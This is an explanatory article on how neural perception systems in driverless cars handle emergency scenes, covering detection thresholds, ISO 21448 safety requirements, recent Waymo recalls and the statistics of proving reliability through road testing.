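# Explaining and verifying how learned perception systems behave in rare emergency scenes

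## What a learned perception system is and why emergency scenes test it

A learned perception system is the part of an automated vehicle that uses sensor signals to identify the objects around it, where they are and how fast they are moving. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings engineers fit to recorded examples instead of writing them by hand. Robotaxis, driver-assistance systems and experimental aircraft landing systems all depend on such networks. They work well enough on ordinary streets that Waymo (2026), the leading American robotaxi operator, reports more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026.

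Driverless cars have had trouble at emergency scenes, where police, fire or medical crews are working or their signals override the normal rules of the road. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department had records of at least 68 incidents in which driverless cars had obstructed or otherwise alarmed crews, according to *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI. Anyone who builds or has to judge a learned perception system would like to know beforehand what it will do when a fire engine is parked across the lane at night. How well they can predict this depends on how the system's network produces its output.

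### From one camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving towards that fire engine. Its front camera produces a frame, which a computer receives as a grid of numbers. A frame of 800 by 600 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, contains 1.44 million numbers (cameras on real cars usually have higher resolution). None of them stands for "truck". Many vehicles also have lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio echoes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras supply meaning, such as the text of a sign or the colour of a light, and radar tracks velocity and works through rain, fog and dust.

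A detector is a network that takes in the frame and puts out a list. Each entry has a class (truck, person, cone), a box giving the object's position, and a confidence score. In many designs the last layer of the network computes a raw number $z$ for each candidate object, and a fixed function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A raw value of 2 becomes a score of 0.88, and a raw value of −0.5 becomes 0.38. For the frame with the fire engine, the list might contain a cone at 0.88, a person at 0.61 and a truck at 0.38. (The figures are made up; the format is standard.)

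The software then applies a detection threshold and ignores any detection that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, the cone and the person stay and the truck disappears. The rest of the car's software then treats the lane as open, even though the network responded to the truck. A threshold of 0.3 would have kept the truck, along with many more false boxes around shadows, reflections and litter. False boxes can also lead to collisions. In July 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise reported that one of its cars had braked hard for a bag blowing in the wind and another vehicle had run into the back of it. No threshold eliminates both missed objects and false boxes, so developers choose a balance, often a different one for each class of object.

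A score of 0.38 for "truck" can be read as a 38% chance of a truck only if someone has checked that about 38% of detections scored near 0.38 were trucks. That check applies only to the kind of frames used in it. If those were daytime frames of moving traffic, the check doesn't show that a score at a fire scene can be read the same way.

A single frame rarely determines the system's output, because a tracker links detections over time and estimates each object's motion. A typical tracker confirms an object only after several detections in a row. If the truck clears the threshold in 60% of frames and the tracker requires three in succession, any given run of three would succeed with probability $0.6^3$, or about 22%, if the frames were independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture, so their results are correlated, and a detector that misses the truck once will probably miss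 it again a tenth of a second later.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026), a survey of incidents in which driverless cars stopped badly, describes the remaining links in the chain. A prediction module estimates where each tracked object will go, a planner computes a path that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law, and a control system turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The planner works only from the perception system's description of the scene, so if the truck is missing from that description, even a faultless planner will drive the car into it.

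### What training leaves behind

Nobody wrote the rule that gave the truck its 0.38. Engineers start with a network whose weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, are random, and a typical detector has millions of them. They also assemble a large set of frames in which people, or other software, have marked the objects. A training program runs each frame $x_i$ through the network, compares the output with the label $y_i$, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over, looking for weights $w$ that make the average error small:

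$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong class or a misplaced box.

If five frames in ten million show a burning car, they make up one two-millionth of the terms in that sum, and the network could get all five wrong with hardly any effect on the average. Developers can count such frames more heavily or repeat them, but only if someone has recorded or simulated the scene.

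Training a perception network produces a set of weights. In a hand-written program, an engineer could search for the branch that handles a burning car and either read it or find that there isn't one. A network has no such branch to inspect. It processes the burning car with the same weights that produce a confident "truck" label for a parked van, and an engineer who read all of them would learn almost nothing about the result. Short of a mathematical proof, the way to find out what the network outputs for a frame is to run it on that frame.

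The network always produces an output, because one can be computed for any grid of the right size. This matters most when the input is unlike the training data, or "out-of-distribution". A plain detector has no built-in way to abstain, and it may miss an object or assign it the wrong class, sometimes with a high score.

A scene can be unfamiliar to a perception system and still fall within the conditions the vehicle is meant to handle. Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer means it to work. When the system cannot operate safely within that domain, it is usually designed to fall back on an action such as slowing, pulling over or stopping. People describe the domain in ordinary words ("city streets, day and night, no heavy snow"), but familiarity depends on which recordings are in the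 training set. A dry city street at two in the morning is inside the domain of most robotaxis. It is still inside if a car is burning there, though the training set may contain nothing like that scene.

### Networks without a separate detector

All of this assumes that the system produces a list of detected objects. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such a network may contain no list of objects, in which case a tester can't lower a detection threshold or check whether a truck is missing from the list. The tester can see that the car failed to brake, but would have to interpret millions of unlabelled numbers in the network's middle layers to learn whether it failed to detect the truck or detected it and still steered badly.

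Waymo argues that this makes pure end-to-end systems unfit for driverless service at its scale. Waymo has an interest in this argument because, as Axios points out, the standards it wants the industry to adopt favour a company with a long head start. But Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has conceded part of the point. He said that Tesla used to build separate modules because that was "so much easier to debug", and gave them up because human values proved so hard to write down as code. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes his remark and argues that both camps exaggerate their differences. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov explains in the article that "end-to-end" describes a way of training in which error signals run back through the whole network, and a network trained this way can still have distinct parts.

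Waymo's own network is of this mixed kind. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, which engineers can compare with what was on the road. It also outputs embeddings, long strings of numbers whose format was learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. The part that generates the car's path receives both, so checking the objects covers only some of what shapes the driving. Waymo adds a separate layer that tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer guards against bad planning, but it is less clear how much it helps when the network misses a truck. Waymo describes the object list as one of the things that make this validation possible, so an object missing from the list could also be missing from the check.

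### Verifying and explaining

People who want to "understand" a network like this may want to verify it or to explain it. Verifying means establishing whether the system meets a stated requirement. For example, the detector might have to report a vehicle with a score of at least 0.5 for any fire engine standing across the lane within 80 metres, at night and in clear air. Testers can check whether the requirement holds on a sample of cases, and for some narrow requirements mathematicians can prove that it holds for every input in a defined set. Explaining means saying what caused a particular output, for example that the detector responded to the reflective stripes on the engine's side and hardly at all to its shape.

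Explanation and verification can each exist without the other. A proof that the detector finds the truck in every image of some set doesn't explain why it does. The remark about stripes, even if true, concerns one frame and guarantees nothing about the next. It is still useful, because a tester who hears it will want to try an engine with sooty stripes. Investigators after a crash need an explanation, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a fleet on the road mostly needs verification. Problems arise when someone offers an explanation in place of verification, because a plausible story about one decision is much easier to produce than evidence about all of them.

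### What crews leave in the road

Emergency scenes test every stage of a perception system. The fire engine is a large and common object, but it is sideways, stationary and lit by its own beacons, while drivers mostly see trucks from behind and in motion. Experiments have found that flashing lights can make a detector's score swing from frame to frame. Microphones may not help, because emergency vehicles sometimes run at night with lights but no siren. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) gives this as a reason to detect the lights themselves.

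Equipment on the ground can also be a problem, because a detector can only assign classes from the list its developers drew up. If the list has no entry for a flare or a hose, the detector can only give it a wrong label or none. A couple of Cruise cars drove over firefighters' hoses in San Francisco. The company then improved its detection of hoses and caution tape, but was still working on detecting hoses that lie flat and empty, according to Future Transport News' *Cruise AVs upgraded for interactions with emergency vehicles*. Smoke is also difficult to detect because it has no edges to draw a box around, and it hides whatever is behind it.

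A system can detect a burning car and still respond wrongly. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead with the lanes beside it physically clear. A planner that only avoids collisions could drive past the fire in one of those lanes. The right response is to turn around or take another street, which requires the system to recognize that the fire is dangerous.

The hardest case is an officer waving cars through a red light. The detector can correctly identify the person, the traffic light and its color, and the car can still do the wrong thing because the officer's gesture overrides the light. Tandon and colleagues observe that police may overrule signals, stop vehicles in the middle of a junction or send them into a lane they would not normally use, and that the standard chain of perception, planning and control has no explicit place for such instructions. In Austin, firefighters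 and police tried for several minutes to wave a group of Waymo cars onward while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars eventually moved after the crews contacted Waymo's remote staff, the Austin Chronicle reported. City officials said the initial blockage did not affect patient care.

Other traffic also changes, as drivers brake, pull over or move towards the lane edges to let an ambulance by. In *SIREN-Bench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated seven such encounters and ran four lidar-based detectors on them. Detection was weakest where traffic was clearing a path, because the yielding cars ended up densely packed and off-centre. The evidence is thin because the study used only one recorded episode of each kind, the detectors had no extra training on the simulator's data, and the simulated sensors were on the emergency vehicle itself rather than on a robotaxi. Still,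 the results suggest that a detector can do worse around an ambulance even when it has no trouble detecting the ambulance itself.

### The letter of July 2026

In a letter to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), reported "a clear pattern" over several months of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. It had documented multiple cases of cars driving straight into places where crews were working, obstructing ambulances and fire crews, or not reacting properly to basic warnings such as flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones.

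Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, called the inability to detect such situations and respond properly a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, this term means a safety-relevant limit in what a system can do, present even when nothing has broken. A car that drives past flares into a fire scene may have working cameras, sound wiring and software that runs exactly as built, so a search for a defective part would find nothing. Morrison said that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and told developers to put their resources into fixing the insufficiency.

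The letter is limited as evidence. Shepardson (2026), in *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, reported for Reuters that NHTSA identified no specific incident or company. An outsider therefore cannot tell how many cases there were, or whether perception, planning or the fallback was at fault in each. Driving into a scene and blocking an ambulance can be opposite failures, the first from too little caution and the second from stopping when unsure and staying put. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* took Waymo to be the obvious target, but Waymo declined to comment and the agency had not opened an investigation. The letter was also not binding. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's review of that summer's policy, notes that the letter set no performance standard and asked developers to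 bring their solutions to meetings by the end of the month.

### How a common scene can be rare

In December 2025, Waymo called a burning vehicle on the road ahead "extremely rare", using the word that Morrison later rejected. In August 2026, a few weeks after the letter, it wrote that its cars deal with "one in a million events" every week.

Both sides are right because they are counting different things. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once every eighty years, while a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, as Waymo's does, meets it every week. Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* reported more than 168,000 encounters with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023. Most of those vehicles were presumably passing or parked, not working at a scene, but even a small fraction would make working scenes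 routine for the fleet. Morrison's count is the relevant one for judging whether a developer should have prepared for them.

Training depends on the number of examples of each arrangement. Suppose that ten features describe a scene, such as the angle of the truck, the lighting, smoke, flares and the position of the officer, and that each can take four values. There are then $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations. A fleet that recorded a thousand emergency scenes a week would have 52,000 after a year, enough to cover at most 5% of them. Real scenes cluster, so the common arrangements would recur often and most of the others would never appear. Public datasets are worse because, as Zhu and colleagues note, they hold only the encounters that someone happened to record.

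A network does not need training examples of every combination, because it is trained to generalise. A cone beside a fire engine, for instance, looks much like a cone at roadworks. Generalisation is less certain when the combination changes the meaning of one of its parts, as the officer's arm changes the meaning of the red light. In such cases, training examples that show each part separately may be of little use.

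Waymo's remedy is to add a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from far beyond driving. The model passes hints to the driving software in situations that Waymo describes as "far outside its standard training data", including the officer's hand signals. Whether such broad knowledge carries over to driving should be tested case by case. Zhu and colleagues gave five general-purpose vision-language models 105 simulated videos of emergency-vehicle encounters. The most accurate model was right only on clips of normal traffic and did not recognise a single near miss or collision. Waymo fine-tunes its model on its own driving data, so it may do much better.

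## Stating what safe behaviour at an emergency scene requires

In its letter, NHTSA told developers to make their cars respond properly at emergency scenes, but did not say what a proper response would be. A tester needs a condition that a car either meets or fails. Car makers already have an international standard for working out such conditions, and Morrison's phrase "functional insufficiency" is one of its defined terms.

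### Dangerous with nothing broken

The older standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a crashed program. It rests on the assumption that a vehicle is safe as long as everything works as designed, but a car can drive into a fire engine with every part in order. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

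Most problems fall clearly under one standard or the other. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which catalogues how cameras, lidar and radar go wrong, puts a light sensor that has lost sensitivity under the older standard. Airborne particles that scatter a sensor's signal, as smoke does, fall under the newer one. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both.

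In ISO's terms, a functional insufficiency can be a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's range. It can also be an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap in the description of what the system is supposed to do. The standard's example of such a gap is an uncommon road sign that a car can't handle because the specification omits it. A detector that gives a sideways fire engine a score of 0.38 has a performance insufficiency, which more training images might fix. But if nobody has decided what the car should do about a fire hose, someone has to decide that before more images can help.

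An insufficiency can have no effect through years of ordinary traffic until some circumstance, called the triggering condition, activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car. For the fire engine, the triggering condition might be darkness, an unusual angle and sweeping beacons together. The camera's detector then misses the fire engine, and the car fails to brake. If the lidar still detects the fire engine, the camera's failure does no harm by itself, so engineers also have to look for insufficiencies that are dangerous only in combination.

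### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. The 2021 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, numbers known hazardous scenarios as Area 2 and unknown hazardous ones as Area 3. The developer's job is to shrink both. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, describes the goal as proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting further unsafe ones is low enough.

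After the San Francisco incidents and the July letter, no developer can call a fire engine in a traffic lane an unknown scenario. But how much is known depends on how finely the scenario is described. "Fire engine in a lane at night" is one entry on a list but covers millions of arrangements, some of which may defeat a detector that handles the rest. A developer who tests ten of them and marks the whole entry as known has counted untested arrangements as known too, which hides much of Area 3 without making the car safer.

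### How far away the car must detect the truck

Suppose a fire engine stands across a freeway lane at night and a driverless car approaches at 30 m/s, or 67 mph. The car travels some distance before its brakes act and more while they slow it. With speed $v$, delay $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, the total is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road, the car travels 15 metres during the delay and 75 metres while braking, so it needs 90 metres to stop. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², braking takes 150 metres and the total rises to 165 metres. The half second has to cover the camera's exposure, the network's computation, the tracker, the planner and the build-up of brake pressure. If the camera delivers ten frames a second and the tracker waits for three detections in a row, 0.2 seconds of the delay pass between the first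 detection and the third.

Both distances leave the car stopped with its bumper touching the truck. Crews work around the truck and often put flares or cones well behind it, so a real requirement would add a margin.

A car that detects the truck at 90 metres could stop in time on a dry road, but on the slippery road it would hit the truck at 21 m/s (47 mph). The developer can meet the requirement by extending the detection range or lowering the speed. With a range of 90 metres, the car could safely drive at about 22 m/s on the slippery surface, but the perception system would then also have to recognise correctly that the surface is slippery.

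### Why an average per frame is the wrong measure

The car must also keep detecting the truck. If the system fails to detect it for one second just as braking should begin on the dry road, the car travels another 30 metres at full speed and hits the truck at 19 m/s.

Developers often score a detector by the share of objects it finds across all test frames, but a good system and a bad one can get the same score. The car takes two seconds to drive from 150 to 90 metres from the truck, and records 20 frames on the way. Consider two hypothetical detectors. Detector A misses the truck in 10% of frames, at random. Detector B finds it in every frame on nine approaches out of ten and in no frame on the tenth, perhaps because the truck is parked at an awkward angle. Both score 90%. If the tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm the truck, A fails to confirm it by the 90-metre mark on about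 one approach in 90,000, while B fails on one in ten. Real detectors fall between the two, probably much closer to B, because their misses tend to come in runs.

The requirement should therefore count approaches. Let $D$ be the distance at which the system first confirms the truck, and $G$ the longest time for which it then loses the truck before the car has stopped. The requirement is

$$P(D \ge d \ \text{ and } \ G \le g) \ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

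where $d$ is the stopping distance plus any margin, $g$ is the longest tolerable gap and $\varepsilon$ is the share of approaches on which the system may fail.

The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on a judgement about acceptable risk. Under ISO 21448, developers set an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, for example one accident per so many kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. As an invented example, if society tolerates one collision with a parked emergency vehicle per 100 million miles and a car meets a blocked lane once per 100,000 miles, the car may fail in one of every 1,000 encounters. If perception gets half of that allowance, $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 2,000, and detector B fails 200 times too often. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 recommends breaking the vehicle's target down to components in this way for highly automated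 vehicles, but gives only vague guidance on how to do it.

Some cues disappear from view while they still apply. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars over their response to people directing traffic. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and reports that 4,488 cars were recalled. A requirement for such scenes has to say how long an instruction stays in force after the officer is out of view, which no score for single frames can capture.

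### Nobody can define an emergency scene in pixels

A tester might want to require that, for every image $x$ in the set $E$, the output $f(x)$ of the detector $f$ contains an obstacle in the lane, where $E$ holds all images of a fire engine across the lane. This requirement is precise except for $E$. Moving the camera by a metre may change nearly all of the 1.44 million numbers in the frame, yet the image still shows a fire engine. A rule that picked out exactly the right images would itself be a perfect detector, and the network would be unnecessary. "Emergency scene" is even harder to define because it depends on what people are doing, so a fire engine parked outside a café while its crew buys lunch doesn't count.

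Engineers get round the problem of specifying safe behaviour, known as the specification problem, by specifying a substitute. The simplest is a set of labelled examples, such as 5,000 images in which the detector must find the truck. Formal proofs usually start from one such image and cover small, defined changes to it. The requirement leaves out anything missing from the set, and large sets can have surprising gaps. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, tagged 1,000 driving frames by named conditions, such as darkness or pedestrians close to vehicles. Only two were night frames, and a random sample of 200 contained neither, so a good average on that sample would have been no evidence about night driving.

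Hüger proposes picking test frames from the risky conditions and reporting where the evidence is thin. Selecting frames this way raised the share that showed a missed pedestrian in a risky condition from 34% to 98.5%. Part of the gain is built into the measure, which counts only frames from the risky conditions that the method favours. The small detector in the trial missed a lower share of pedestrians in the selected frames (87%) than in the random ones (95.5%). The warning about thin evidence is the more useful half of the proposal, because two night scenes are too few to test performance at night, however the frames are selected.

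A second substitute is a list of numbers that describes a simulated scene, such as the truck's angle and distance, the density of the smoke and the timing of the beacons. A simulator turns the list into images. The set of scenes then has exact limits, such as every angle from 0 to 90 degrees and every distance from 90 to 165 metres, and a computer can search it. The requirement does not cover anything the list has no number for, and it does not establish whether a network responds to simulated smoke as it does to real smoke.

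The third approach is to specify consequences. For example, the car must not touch anything, pass within two metres of a person on foot, or hold up an ambulance for more than ten seconds. Nobody has to define the scene, and the test covers the whole car. But a car would still pass if it mistook a beacon for a red traffic light and stopped in front of a fire engine, or if it never detected the engine but happened to be in the next lane. The test also misses any harm that nobody listed, so a car that blocks an ambulance would pass a test that checks only for collisions.

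Researchers often simulate a scene and judge the vehicle's behaviour by its consequences. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents write a scene into a file and a simulator runs it. The scene counts as a triggering condition if the vehicle breaks a safety constraint at any moment of the run. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a similar method in ISO 21448, which combines a triggering condition with a driving situation and passes or fails the vehicle based on its response. Anyone can repeat tests built this way, but they depend on a realistic simulator and a complete list of harms.

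### When stopping is also wrong

Stopping short of the fire engine meets the distance requirement, but the car may then block the next ambulance or, on a freeway, be hit from behind. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines remotely driven vehicles that brake when they lose their connection, and finds that the risk of a rear-end collision is not negligible. It argues that choosing a fallback that can't deal safely with foreseeable situations is itself an insufficiency of specification.

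Developers can settle such conflicts by ranking the duties and adding conditions. The car might have to stop short of the truck, then move aside at walking pace if an ambulance approaches from behind and there is free space, but never towards people on foot. Each condition adds something the perception system must detect (the ambulance, the free space, the people), so a more sensible rule can be harder for the system to support.

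Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 because their software wrongly ranked the duty not to impede a school bus above the duty to stop for it. The cars were programmed not to impede priority vehicles, which included school buses. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), when cars were stopped or stopping for a school bus with flashing lights, the software sometimes classified them as being in its way, and they drove on. The duty not to impede had not caused this behaviour until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what others will do. In the terms of ISO 21448, an update to one part of the software had made a known scenario hazardous. Waymo engineers did not identify the cause until October.

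Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. Its fix ranked staying stopped for the bus above getting out of the way. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that NHTSA was examining whether the fix had failed, because most of the recorded violations came after it. Those later violations may have had other causes.

### Missing a cue and giving it too little weight

The cars in the school-bus recall had detected the bus, since they were already stopping for it, but they gave it too little weight against another duty. To a bystander, this priority failure can look the same as a perception failure, in which the cue never reaches the planner.

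Waymo's flood recall is an unusually clear example of a priority failure. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A better flood detector might not have helped. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher.

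Engineers can often tell a perception failure from a planning failure by replaying a recorded event with the missing object manually added to the perception system's output. The fault was in perception if the car now brakes for the fire engine, and in the planner if it drives on. An end-to-end network without an object list has no obvious place to make that change.

Even with such a list, uncertainty can make it hard to tell a perception problem from a problem of priorities. A planner might put the chance of deep water at 30% and the harm of entering it at 10 units, against 5 units for stopping on a fast road. The expected harm of driving on is 3, so it drives on. If that decision is wrong, either the 30% was too low, which is a perception problem, or the 10 was, which is a problem of priorities. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo's recall over freeway construction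 zones, lists both kinds of failure as possible causes.

A requirement for the fire engine therefore needs two parts. The first covers what the perception system must report and by what distance, and the second covers what the car must do once it has a correct report. A tester who checks only whether the car stopped won't know whether to repair the perception system or the system that acts on its reports.

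## How much test driving can show about rare scenes

A developer can check such a requirement by driving cars past many emergency scenes and counting the failures. The last section's hypothetical limit allowed the whole car to fail at one in every 1,000 blocked lanes. Suppose the developer applies that limit to all emergency scenes, and the cars have made no mistakes so far. The more scenes they have handled, the stronger the evidence that they meet the limit.

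### Three thousand scenes without a failure

Let $p$ be the chance that the car fails at an emergency scene picked at random. Assume that the scenes are independent, so the result at one does not change the odds at the next. The car then gets through $n$ scenes without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, it has a 90% chance of getting through 100 scenes, so a clean record of 100 shows almost nothing. Its chance of getting through 3,000 is only 5%. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

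$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. Equivalently, $n$ scenes without a failure put a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate.

The 95% figure means that a car that fails in at least 1 in 1,000 scenes would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular car has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

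Even a car that fails in only 1 scene in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has just a 22% chance of completing 3,000 scenes without a failure. A developer can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test, with about 4,740 scenes if one failure is allowed or about 6,300 if two are. The developer has to choose the length in advance, because extending the test until the results look good raises the chance of passing an unsafe car above 5%.

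ISO 21448 uses the same formula, with distance in place of scenes, to determine when a road test can stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this rule holds only if the test covers the known and unknown hazardous scenarios well enough, for instance through the choice of routes. For example, a test fleet that drove only in daylight could complete the required distance without passing a fire engine at night.

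### From scenes to miles

If a robotaxi meets a working emergency scene once every 50,000 miles, the 3,000 clean scenes take 150 million miles, and the 4,740 scenes with one failure among them take 237 million. The rate is a guess, and the distances scale with it. If scenes turn up every 10,000 miles, the 3,000 clean scenes take only 30 million miles.

A fleet that drives four million miles a week would cover 150 million miles in about nine months. That is practical for a large operator, but much less so for a new company that wants to know whether its cars are safe before it removes the human drivers. Both would also have to keep the software unchanged until the test was over.

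### The classic calculations

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis existed, and their targets were far stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once every ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

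The two NASA researchers also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. For one experimental program, the line reached the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing whether joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. The same objection applies when a developer multiplies a camera detector's miss rate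 by a lidar detector's and presents the product as the chance that both miss the fire engine.

Butler and Finelli assumed that the software has the same chance of failing on every input, and noted that the problem gets harder if that chance changes over time. A target of 1 failure in 1,000 scenes is much less strict than theirs, so nine months of driving could be enough to test it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean record implies about the future. They took an observer with no prior opinion of the system, who has watched it run for a time $t_0$ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

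$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

so the odds are even that it will last as long again. After 3,000 clean scenes there is a 75% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, and a 50% chance for the next 3,000. In other words, a fleet that spent nine months passing the test has an even chance of at least one failure in the following nine months. This is compatible with the earlier limit, because the same observer would be 95% sure that the failure rate is below $3/n$.

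Littlewood and Strigini also gave data showing how slowly testing improves reliability. Engineers tested a command-and-control system and fixed each fault they found. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they are rare. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only remedy Littlewood and Strigini saw was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

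The best-known estimate for cars comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report by the research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

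At the time of RAND's estimate, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, just short of RAND's 275 million. RAND's conditions are harder to meet than the distance, because those miles must be free of deaths and the cars' failure rate must stay the same throughout. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes.

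### What counts as a separate trial

Waymo cars of the same type run much the same software, so the company can add their miles together as tests of one driver. For the same reason, several cars meeting the same fire are not independent trials. If five cars pass each fire and all respond alike, 3,000 encounters count as only 600 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Failures also occur in clusters, as when seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on one day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by treating the chance of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown.

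According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a claim about reliability only for the software version that the testers drove, and each new version needs some road testing of its own. Clean encounters with school buses on earlier versions, for instance, would have given no warning of the update that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. A strict tester would therefore restart the count at every release, so a developer who updates every few weeks would never reach 3,000.

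The count also depends on someone correctly judging which encounters were failures. A log may record only that something went wrong, and not whether the car drove into the scene or stopped needlessly in front of an ambulance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either lets the car's plan go ahead or intervenes. It finds that records without the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. It also notes that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. To judge that, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, using a model of how everyone else on the road would have behaved.

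### Kinds of scene that nobody has recorded

New kinds of emergency scene keep turning up, and a method from wartime codebreaking can estimate how many are still missing. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort the $N$ recorded scenes into types, and let $N_1$ be the number of types that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next scene belongs to a type not yet on record is

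$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

To see why, we can remove one recorded scene at random and check whether its type appears elsewhere in the record. The chance that it does not is $N_1/N$, because $N_1$ of the $N$ recorded scenes are the only ones of their type.

Suppose the 3,000 scenes fall into 500 types, and 240 of those types appear only once. A tester should then expect about 8% of future scenes to be of new types, which a list of test scenarios built from the record would miss.

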